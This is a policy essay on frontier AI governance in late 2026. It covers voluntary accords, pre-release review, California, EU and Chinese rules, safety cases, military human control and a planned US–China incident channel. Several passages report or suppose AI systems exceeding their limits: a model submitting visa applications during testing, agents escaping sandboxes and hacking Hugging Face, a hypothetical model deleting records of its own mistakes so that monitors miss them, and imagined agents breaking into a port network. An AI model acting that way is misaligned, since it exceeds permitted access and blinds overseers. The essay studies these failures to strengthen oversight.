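This structure is sensible because the people running the controls do not make the final judgment on whether they work. But the layers can fail together if the auditor and the board committee only read reports from the internal team, because they will then repeat its mistakes. The wording quoted in the Free Press Journal's *Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) calls for "independent assessments" but leaves each company to negotiate how much its auditor may see.

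The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety.

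At first the Accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House published dates it had agreed with the six companies (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

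These dates make it easier to see whether a company has done anything. However, auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Each company also writes the standards it will be audited against, so a company with weak standards could pass more easily than one with demanding standards.

The four layers also leave out a tested halt, protection for staff and any duty to report accidents to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House partly filled the last gap in October, when its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report incidents. In *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026), a State Department spokesman said an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. This prompted the task force's first action.

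### Government access before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that he had postponed in May. It created a voluntary framework under which the government can examine "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before their release. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, and PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* attributes the cut to industry objections.

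WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the order does not require government approval before release and relies on incentives instead of legal enforcement. The government has also kept its evaluation framework secret from all but a select group of companies, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

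The government has more power than the order suggests. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, likewise calls the arrangement "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime".

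The Anthropic case is good evidence that the US government can stop a release. But a company cannot prepare for criteria it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply them equally. A later administration could also abandon the practice without changing any law.

Congress has not replaced it with a statute. On the day of the Accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a federal review bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, and under that procedure a single objection blocks a bill. This account comes from Warner's office, as reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026). The Senate never voted on the bill, so the episode is little evidence of how much support it had.

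Three stronger bills were before Congress in early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- **SAFE AI Act:** Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before staff use as well as release. The Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous model.
- **MONITOR Act:** Developers would need a licence to release an advanced model, and independent organisations would check it.
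- **FRONTIER Act:** Independent organisations would also check models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the minimum safeguards in the table, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law. The power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

Even a compulsory test can have little effect if the regulator is short of staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of a proposal for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, to evaluate every frontier model. The centre could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A company would then benefit from submitting its model when the testers were busiest. It would be safer to limit the model's use until the tests are complete, even if the deadline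 has passed.

### Laws already in force

Binding rules exist in several places, but none includes the whole floor:

| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | Main duties | Important gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, no penalties | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Companies set their own standards |
| June 2026 order | Voluntary for companies | Government access before release | Secret criteria, no tests before staff use |
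| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety plan, report serious incidents | No compulsory outside audit |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law, but takes effect in January 2027 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act binding, code optional | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents | Excludes military use |
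| China's 2023 generative AI rules | Binding | Security assessment before many public services launch | Exclude research not offered to the public |
| OpenAI's safety cases | Company policy | Written safety argument and review at each stage | OpenAI can change the policy |
| US directive on autonomous weapons | Binding inside the Pentagon | Testing and senior review | Exemptions and waivers |

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face its full requirements. They must publish a safety plan and follow it, which makes any voluntary promise in the plan enforceable. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue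 for any company under the full requirements and far less for the leading developers.

California's law defines a reportable incident narrowly. Loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so a lawyer could dispute whether the law required a report. A minimum standard meant to prevent accidents needs to cover harmless escapes too, because they reveal the same weaknesses as harmful ones.

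Reporting deadlines also vary widely. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. The EU code sets limits between two and 15 days depending on the harm, with five days for a serious security breach such as a model copying itself out of the company. China's general rule for cyber incidents requires network operators to report major ones within four hours. All these deadlines are counted from when somebody discovers the incident, so they cannot make up for poor monitoring.

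Serious incidents are also hard to define. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, a reportable "critical" incident still had no settled definition. A simple physical trigger, such as a model connecting to a network outside its permitted list, would be easier to apply, though it would produce many trivial reports. A short form for minor events could keep the burden low.

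The EU's code of practice is one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did in 2025, but the Act still applies to it. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers that follow the code are also expected to have their riskiest models evaluated by outsiders, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. In these respects Europe is closer than the United States to having binding minimum safeguards.

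China's 2023 rules require a security assessment before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The rules are strict, but much of the assessment concerns illegal or politically sensitive content. A Chinese laboratory could comply with the rules and still lose control of an AI agent during research.

SB 53 also protects staff who report danger, but its main protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. It may not cover contractors or an engineer on another team who notices missing logs. Wider protection would slow developers down very little, if at all. Basu cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, OpenAI's staff had raised concerns, but nobody outside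 management was required to respond.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

OpenAI introduced safety cases for its models in 2026. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. This review requirement is one of the few existing measures that trigger tests at the right time.

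A safety case for an AI agent might claim that the agent cannot do serious harm outside its sandbox. The company could support this by showing that the agent lacks the ability to escape, that the sandbox withstood determined escape attempts, or that monitors would stop an escape in time. The first argument weakens whenever the model improves, so a company with a rapidly improving model has to rely more on containment and monitoring.

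Safety cases suit AI because developers use many different designs, and a fixed checklist would soon be out of date. But they give whoever writes them a lot of control over which dangers to discuss. OpenAI's safety cases will be much more valuable if an outside reviewer can reject them.

### Human authority over the use of force

Armed forces need their own minimum safeguards because civilian AI laws mostly exclude the military. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, and the July text of *The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) excluded lawful federal activity from the risks it covered.

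The main American rule is the January 2023 version of Pentagon Directive 3000.09. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every strike. Most weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action need senior approval before development and again before use. They must also undergo realistic testing, and should end an attack or request instructions if they cannot complete it within the time and area the commander intended.

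The directive lets some weapons skip the senior review. It exempts some defensive systems that protect bases or ships from attacks too fast for people to handle, as long as an operator supervises them. This probably covers systems like Patriot. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, and a government that thinks it is in an arms race may consider many needs urgent.

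Another gap is that the directive's review for autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still decides. An officer who received 300 recommendations in an eight-hour shift would have an average of 96 seconds for each, with no breaks. If the software were right 99% of the time, about three recommendations per shift would be wrong, and an officer who had just approved a hundred correct ones would have little reason to suspect the next.

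A stronger rule would limit how many decisions one person may handle and require the software to show its evidence. The military could test the rule by adding known errors to exercises and counting how many the officers catch. There may be no time for someone to approve each shot against a ballistic missile, but a commander can still decide in advance where, when and against what kind of target the weapon may fire automatically.

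### One model from training to release

Suppose a company keeps the whole floor while it develops a model called Cedar, which writes software and works as an agent.

In the fifth week of training, an agent practising web searches finds a gap in the network restrictions and reaches an outside server. Monitoring raises an alert after 15 minutes, and an engineer stops the job within another minute. The company reports the escape the next day, though under American law in December 2026 it might have had no duty to tell anyone. The gap was in widely used software, so the government warns other developers before their own agents find it. The safeguards limit the damage but do not prevent it, because an agent can copy a lot of data in 15 minutes.

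Cedar also deletes records of its own mistakes about once in every 10,000 tasks. The company tests it on 5,000 tasks before letting staff use it. The chance that the fault never appears in those tests is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 61%, so the company will probably miss it. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the company would need to run about 30,000 tasks, and even that assumes Cedar behaves the same way in tests as in real work.

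Staff then give Cedar 200,000 tasks in a week, and it deletes records about 20 times. If the monitor has an even chance of detecting each deletion, independently of the others, it will miss all 20 only about once in a million weeks. But if the monitor relies on the same records that Cedar deletes, it could miss every deletion. An auditor would find this problem by secretly deleting some records to see whether anybody notices, but not by reading the monitoring policy.

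Suppose the auditor only reads the policy. An engineer later notices that records are missing, but release is ten days away and a manager wants to postpone the investigation until afterwards. Because the engineer can go directly to the board committee and the regulator without risking dismissal, the company finds the fault and delays the release by two weeks. The outcome still depends on one person's persistence, as it did with Petrov, but the minimum safeguards make it easier for that person to act.

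Government testers find that the repaired model is very good at hacking, so the company restricts that ability to approved customers. Three months after release, the company adds a feature that lets thousands of Cedar agents exchange messages. The rules require new tests because they cover major upgrades as well as the original release.

The minimum safeguards work best against faults that appear early, leave evidence and give people time to respond, so some accidents would still happen. One customer's Cedar agents might interact badly with another company's agents, a combination neither developer would have tested. Someone could steal the model and run it without any of the company's controls. The model might also behave well in every test and cause harm only in a situation nobody had thought to test.

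### Compliance on paper

A company could technically meet every requirement while changing very little. The American military did something similar, according to Bruce Blair, when it installed coded locks on its Minuteman missiles and then set the codes to zeros.

Safety cases can fail in the same way. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, yet the customer accepted the work as complete.

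Outside auditors have a further problem if the company they inspect chooses and pays them. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this in an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants normally hired their own auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements.

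The reformed auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. This is strong evidence that the rules for choosing and paying auditors affect both the reports and the companies' behaviour. Auditing AI is harder because an inspector can measure smoke from a chimney but has no comparable instrument for alignment. Still, similar rules would help with checks that are easy to repeat, such as whether a sandbox is isolated or a halt works.

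Under the Accord, by contrast, companies hire their own auditors. A government could cheaply improve this arrangement by assigning auditors from an approved list and having a second team repeat a sample of the tests. The minimum safeguards should also favour evidence that is hard to fake. For example, a successful surprise drill is much better evidence than a document describing how a drill would work.

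None of this eliminates the risk that companies will comply only on paper. A company knows more about its systems than any inspector does, and a regulator that depends on the industry for its staff may become too friendly with it. But even weak paperwork can help after an accident, because a court can compare what the company promised with what it did.

### Costs for smaller developers

Many safety costs do not grow in proportion to a company's size. Suppose tests, audits and extra staff cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion, but 20% for one earning $100 million. Large companies could therefore support minimum safeguards partly because the expense keeps out smaller competitors.

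Europe's data protection law provides some evidence for this worry. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites when enforcement began in 2018 (*Privacy and Market Concentration*, 2023). Within a week, the sites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. The sites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted longer in advertising.

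California reserves its fullest duties for companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the $20 million would be at most 4% of revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company with rich investors and no customers could train a very capable model. In a close race, a single exempt competitor can put pressure on everyone else.

A better approach is to base the duties on what a model can do and help small developers pay for them. A government laboratory could run the tests for free, and companies that build on a model already tested by others could reuse the results for the parts they have not changed. A small company whose models have no dangerous abilities would need only a short screening test. If a small company's model can break into computers as well as the best models can, the company should have to contain it just as securely, even though this costs it proportionally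 more.

A barrier to small companies would reduce the pressure that large companies face from customers and give them more influence over their regulator. Some models of AI races suggest that fewer developers would mean less risk, so the barrier might also improve safety, but this is a weak reason to accept it.

Secret rules also put smaller laboratories at a disadvantage, but this one is easier to avoid. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories complained in August that the federal review framework was private. Companies that attend the White House meetings can design their models to pass the review, while others have to guess the criteria. The government could publish the criteria and keep only the test questions secret, so that every developer would know what to prepare for and none could train a model on the answers.

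## Minimum agreements between rival states

Domestic safety rules cannot protect a country from accidents in a rival's laboratories. A governance floor therefore needs an international half, which could contain five items:

- an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents
- advance notice of dangerous tests
- human control over the launch of nuclear weapons
- restraint towards each other's nuclear command systems
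- an exchange of safety methods that reveal little about capabilities

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to keep nuclear decisions under human control and had agreed in outline on a channel for communicating about incidents. They were also planning to exchange testing methods, but had announced no agreement on notifying each other of tests or on nuclear command systems. None of these measures would limit how capable either side's AI may become.

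### Proposals for armed forces

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, and Paul Scharre drew up a longer list of confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They worried that militaries would field AI systems that fail in unexpected ways, and borrowed several ideas from Cold War agreements.

| Proposal from 2021 | Purpose | United States and China in December 2026 |
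|---|---|---|
| Official and unofficial talks | Explain how each side sees the risks | AI dialogue under way |
| Openness about testing | Show that new systems work before use | Plan to exchange testing practices |
| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | Set rules for encounters between unmanned ships or aircraft | No announced agreement |
| Markings and off-limits areas | Show others what they have met, and keep it away from tense places | No announced agreement |
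| Human control of nuclear launch | Prevent a machine from starting a nuclear war | Affirmed in each government's own account of the 2024 Lima meeting |
| No nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles | Keep a crew who can question an order | No announced agreement |

This list is about armed forces, but the known escapes of 2026 began in companies' research and testing, so a minimum agreement today also has to cover civilian systems.

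Advance notice of a test is most useful when the test could look like an attack or do harm outside the test site. A navy could announce a trial of 50 unmanned boats near a disputed reef just as it would announce live firing. Notice of laboratory tests is harder to justify. If a company had to announce a test of a new model's hacking ability, its rivals would learn that the model was nearly ready. A sensible rule would require notice of tests in which agents can reach the open internet or unmanned weapons operate near the other side's forces, and would exempt sealed tests.

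Rival states give up very little by promising to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, since neither government wants a computer to start a nuclear war. But a president with eight minutes to decide, whose only information about an attack comes from AI software, is still formally in control. A more useful promise would also require evidence from at least one sensor that does not depend on AI.

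Horowitz and Scharre go further and propose keeping nuclear weapons off unmanned vehicles. A bomber crew can turn back if an order makes no sense, while an unmanned bomber can only follow its program or commands sent by radio. Russia has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, Poseidon, so an agreement between the United States and China alone would not cover the best-known example.

Restraint towards nuclear command systems means not attacking or breaking into the networks that detect missiles and carry launch orders. James Acton's *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018) explains how such an attack could start a nuclear war by mistake. Some American satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also help defend against conventional ones. China might attack them to win a conventional war, and American leaders might conclude that a nuclear strike was coming. Spying causes a similar problem,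 because a program that can copy messages from a command network may also be able to shut it down.

An AI agent could break into a rival state's military network without any person having chosen that target. To reduce this risk, each government could bar its agents from all of the other side's military networks unless a senior official orders otherwise. The ban would cover all military networks because a list of the nuclear command networks to avoid would also show the rival what to target. This would make accidental intrusions less likely, though it would not end espionage.

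### What the two governments have agreed

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. They did not define "control" or set up any way to check it.

US and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, but regular talks did not follow. In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, Lim and Kok (2026) describe the idea as discussed but not yet formal at that point.

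The incident channel began as an American proposal on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and suggested a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, adds that China's state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

A few days later, Xi visited Washington and the two governments announced the dialogue and the channel in almost identical words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, each only three sentences long. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the governments also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

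| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Washington, September 2026 | An "SI Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November", and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November", and a channel for "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent: no major military operation without human involvement. Trump: "minimum guardrails" | Xi: the two countries should keep AI "under human control" |

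The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (SI), according to Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI". The difference in wording is harmless as long as both sides mean the same systems. It would matter if one government later argued that an ordinary model was not "super" enough to require a warning.

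The accounts of the Shenzhen talks on 19 November differ much more. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he limited the agreement to "major" military actions and operations. The broader version would require a person to take part whenever a drone chose a target, while the narrower one might only require a person to approve the start of a campaign.

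China's published account contains neither version. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the sentence about human control reports what Xi said the two countries should do, and it does not mention the military. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military agreement would work.

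Trump told NBC that both leaders wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

The vagueness may be deliberate. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts of the May summit and found a "mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington publicizing deals and Beijing a doctrine. Such ambiguity helps leaders announce a success, but it would be a serious problem for two duty officers with a few hours to deal with an escaped AI system.

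### What the incident channel lacks

The most detailed public description of the channel is from a speech Bessent prepared for 10 November. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reports that he expected a direct channel through which either country could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models. He did not give a start date or explain how officials would handle the alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Neither Bessent nor Xinhua reported after Shenzhen that the channel had opened, so it was probably not yet working in early December.

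| Question | Public answer so far | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a call? | A "serious" incident | A model enters a system in the other country without permission, or may have copied itself beyond its developer's control |
| Must a government call? | No stated duty | Yes, even if nobody is hurt |
| Who answers? | Not announced | A named office, staffed at all hours, that can reach developers and the armed forces |
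| How fast? | "Promptly" | A first message within an hour of the government finding out, and a reply within 30 minutes |
| Can the victim call first? | Not announced | Yes, to ask whether an intrusion is an accident |

Economic officials have led the talks on both sides. Bessent and He are good negotiators, but neither commands the people who would trace an intrusion. The planned military memorandum could help if an AI agent entered a defence network. But an agent could easily move between civilian and military systems, and officials using the two separate channels might then give different explanations.

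An hourly deadline also depends on companies telling their governments quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese, even a perfectly reliable hotline between Washington and Beijing would have helped during most of that week only if China had used it to ask about the attack.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel should have named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures. He thinks these would help the two sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He also said the two governments can set up a channel without trusting each other first, as long as they accept that they share some vulnerabilities.

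### An imaginary escape

Suppose an American company is training AI agents to find flaws in software. Some of the agents escape through a rented server and enter a Chinese port operator's network, where they copy files and take control of several computers. The port's engineers shut down part of the network as a precaution, and cranes stop working as a result.

The company's monitoring detects the connections six hours later. Engineers stop the agents they control, but copies may still be running on the rented server. Two hours after that, the company tells the American government, and a duty officer sends Beijing a first message within the hour.

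| The first message should include | It should leave out |
|---|---|
| A statement that AI agents from an American company have escaped, and that the government did not order the intrusion | How the company trained the model, and how capable it is |
| Internet addresses, account names and file names that identify the agents | Full details of any software flaw that nobody has fixed |
| The Chinese networks that appear in the company's records | What American spies know about those networks |
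| When the company stopped the agents, and whether copies may survive | How the company's monitoring works |
| What the United States does not yet know, and when it will write again | Guesses about the cause |

The hardest choice is how much to disclose about the software flaw. If the American officer describes it fully, Chinese hackers could use it against other targets. If the officer leaves it out, the agents may spread to more Chinese networks. A reasonable compromise is to send the Chinese side instructions for blocking the attack and give the full details to the software's maker, which can then fix the flaw for everyone.

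Protecting intelligence sources can also make warnings less specific. American spies may already be watching the port and know that the agents have reached a computer that does not appear in the company's records. Warning China about that computer would reveal the spying. The officer could instead ask the port to search all its systems, which is less helpful but reveals less.

The Chinese duty officer should confirm receipt at once, without accepting the American explanation. The port can disconnect the affected computers and block the listed addresses whether it faces an accident or an attack. Only retaliation depends on intent, so it can wait while investigators look for evidence.

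Several clues would help them:

- **Timing:** A warning that arrives before the victim notices anything is more consistent with an accident.
- **Accuracy:** The addresses and file names should match the port's own records.
- **Targets:** Agents that also broke into American and European companies were probably not attacking China in particular.
- **Behaviour:** Agents looking for the answers to a test leave different traces from agents looking for military plans.
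- **Halt:** The activity should stop when the American company says it has stopped its agents.

An attacker could fake some of these clues, so investigators should give them different weights. Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely. They expect an early warning in 60% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, so receiving one raises their estimate of the chance of an accident to about 86%. The agents then stop on schedule. The officials expect this in 80% of accidents and 40% of attacks, because an attacker can also have its agents stop on schedule. The stop raises their estimate only to about 92%.

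Next, engineers find some of the agents inside a missile-warning network. The officials would expect this in 2% of accidents and 20% of attacks, so their estimate of the chance that this was an accident falls to about 55%. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the clues are independent. But the example shows why restraint towards nuclear command systems would make the channel more useful, since an honest warning could lose most of its credibility if the agents turned up in such a network.

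A government could also launch a real attack, call it an accident, and use the channel to buy time. This risk is a good reason to disconnect the computers first and to expect a full technical report within weeks, preferably from investigators outside the company. It is a weaker reason to go without a channel, since an attacker could make the same excuse through an embassy or in public.

### When inspection makes a state less safe

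Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that a state may reject inspection even if it does not plan to cheat. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may also help the other side attack. If inspections thorough enough to build confidence would also reveal too much to be safe, two states may fail to reach an agreement that both would have kept.

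Coe and Vaynman found evidence of this problem among the interwar great powers, between the Cold War superpowers, and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had some reason for its fears. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

In a simplified model, a state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *q*. Cheating stops being worthwhile when (1 − *q*)*G* is no greater than *qL*, so *q* must be at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). The agreement is worth *B* to an honest state, but inspection does that state harm equal to *Eq*, which grows as inspectors see more. The state will therefore accept inspection only up to *q* = *B*/*E*.

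| Case (*L* = 5, *B* = 6) | *q* needed to deter cheating | Highest *q* the state accepts | Can they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempting to cheat (*G* = 10), revealing inspection (*E* = 12) | 67% | 50% | No |
| Tempting to cheat (*G* = 10), less revealing inspection (*E* = 6) | 67% | 100% | Yes |
| Less tempting to cheat (*G* = 3), revealing inspection (*E* = 12) | 38% | 50% | Yes |

Engineers can therefore make an agreement possible by inventing inspections that reveal less, or diplomats can do so by choosing rules that offer little reward for cheating.

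To check that a company was not secretly training a forbidden AI model, inspectors might need to know where its chips are, what they are running and how the company trains its models. A rival could use the same information to sabotage a data centre or copy the company's methods. In a Perry World House collection of papers, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its military and civilian uses are closely connected and often work in the same way. Nuclear weapons need special facilities that satellites can often find, but a data centre running a military model looks much like one running a chatbot.

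One proposal is to make military AI easier to recognise. Leading states and companies would agree on common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify, and companies that complied would get better access to government contracts and markets. This incentive is plausible for companies that want to sell openly, but weaker for an army that benefits from hiding what it has. The standards also would not reveal a civilian model that an army uses in secret.

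### Items that need little inspection

Most of the proposed minimum is closer to the third row of the table, because cheating would bring little advantage or the other side would notice it without sending inspectors.

| Item | How the other side could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Regular test messages and timed replies | Whether a government hides an accident |
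| Notice of outdoor military tests | Satellites, radars and nearby ships | Small tests |
| Notice of tests on the open internet | Unusual traffic on its own networks | Tests that leave no trace there |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Very little | The actual launch procedure |
| Restraint towards nuclear command systems | Searching its own systems for intruders | Intruders it fails to find |
| Exchange of safety methods | Trying the method itself | Whether the sender uses it |

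A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control is almost impossible to verify, but a government has its own strong reason to honor it. A secret automatic launch system would threaten the state that built it, because a false alarm could lead to that state's destruction. The promise is still useful at home, where officials could cite it against a proposal to automate the decision to save time.

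An agreement not to break into each other's command systems is the weakest item. Both sides would be strongly tempted to cheat, because successful intrusions go undetected and both militaries probably think that access to the other's command network would be valuable in a war. A written agreement might make each side less careless about intrusions and give the victim an agreed place to complain when it finds one, but relying on it for more than that would be dangerous.

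Even if test messages show that the channel works, a government may not use it to report an embarrassing accident. The temptation to hide one can be strong, as when Britain concealed the Windscale report and the Soviet Union stayed silent about Sverdlovsk. Governments have less reason to hide an incident that crosses a border, because the victim may discover it anyway. The channel is therefore more likely to carry honest warnings about agents that have already reached the other country than about agents that have escaped only within their own.

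### Safety methods that rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, examines the risks of sharing safety research between rivals. The research might make AI systems more capable, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm. These risks depend heavily on the subject. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues conclude that methods of verifying claims about AI, and shared procedures for handling it safely, may be suitable for cooperation.

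Safety research can help competitors. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for instance, began partly as a way to make AI follow people's intentions, but it also made chatbots much more useful as products. A government that shares such a method with a rival helps it compete as well as make its AI safer.

Sharing is usually less risky if governments exchange procedures and keep the results private. American and Chinese laboratories could share a form for reporting incidents, a checklist for isolating test computers, or a way of timing how quickly staff can halt a model. None of these reveals how capable a particular model is. Questions that test whether a model can help build a biological weapon are more dangerous to share, because they may show which steps are difficult. A list of successful ways around a model's safeguards could help people misuse the model.

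Research on verification could also make inspections less revealing. For example, a device might confirm that a data centre had kept within an agreed limit without showing what it was computing. But both sides would have to trust the device, which is one reason to develop it together. An imported device could contain hidden spying equipment, while experts from both countries could at least examine a jointly designed one.

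Bessent said in his speech that the two countries expected to exchange methods for evaluating and testing models before release. This could fit Bucknall and colleagues' advice if officials separate general procedures from the most sensitive tests. Neither government has published a list of what it would share.

The exchange may also have to include tools for defenders, because a country might receive a prompt warning and still struggle to act on it. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that safeguards on closed American models prevented his team from using them to respond to the July attack. The team used an open model from China instead, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

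### The case against expecting much

China has often been hard to reach when the United States most wanted to talk. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American aircraft mistakenly bombed China's embassy in Belgrade, and Beijing declined to talk after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023. A better telephone line would probably not have helped in either case. Chinese leaders may want time to agree on a position, or may think a quick conversation would let the United States escape the consequences of its actions.

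An AI incident would probably make it even harder to get answers from China over a crisis hotline. The Chinese officer who picks up the phone may have to discuss an intrusion that nobody in Beijing understands yet. Confirming that AI agents reached a particular network would also tell the United States that the network is vulnerable. The safest choice for the officer's career may be to say nothing until someone senior decides what to do.

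Both sides also have reasons to distrust the talks themselves. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials see the talks as a source of insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They meant this as an argument for holding the talks, but a Chinese official could see it as a reason to avoid them. In May, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Bessent said he did not think the talks would happen if China were leading the race, and that the United States would set out its own best practices and "roll those out to the world". Chinese state media and commentators think Washington sought the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026).

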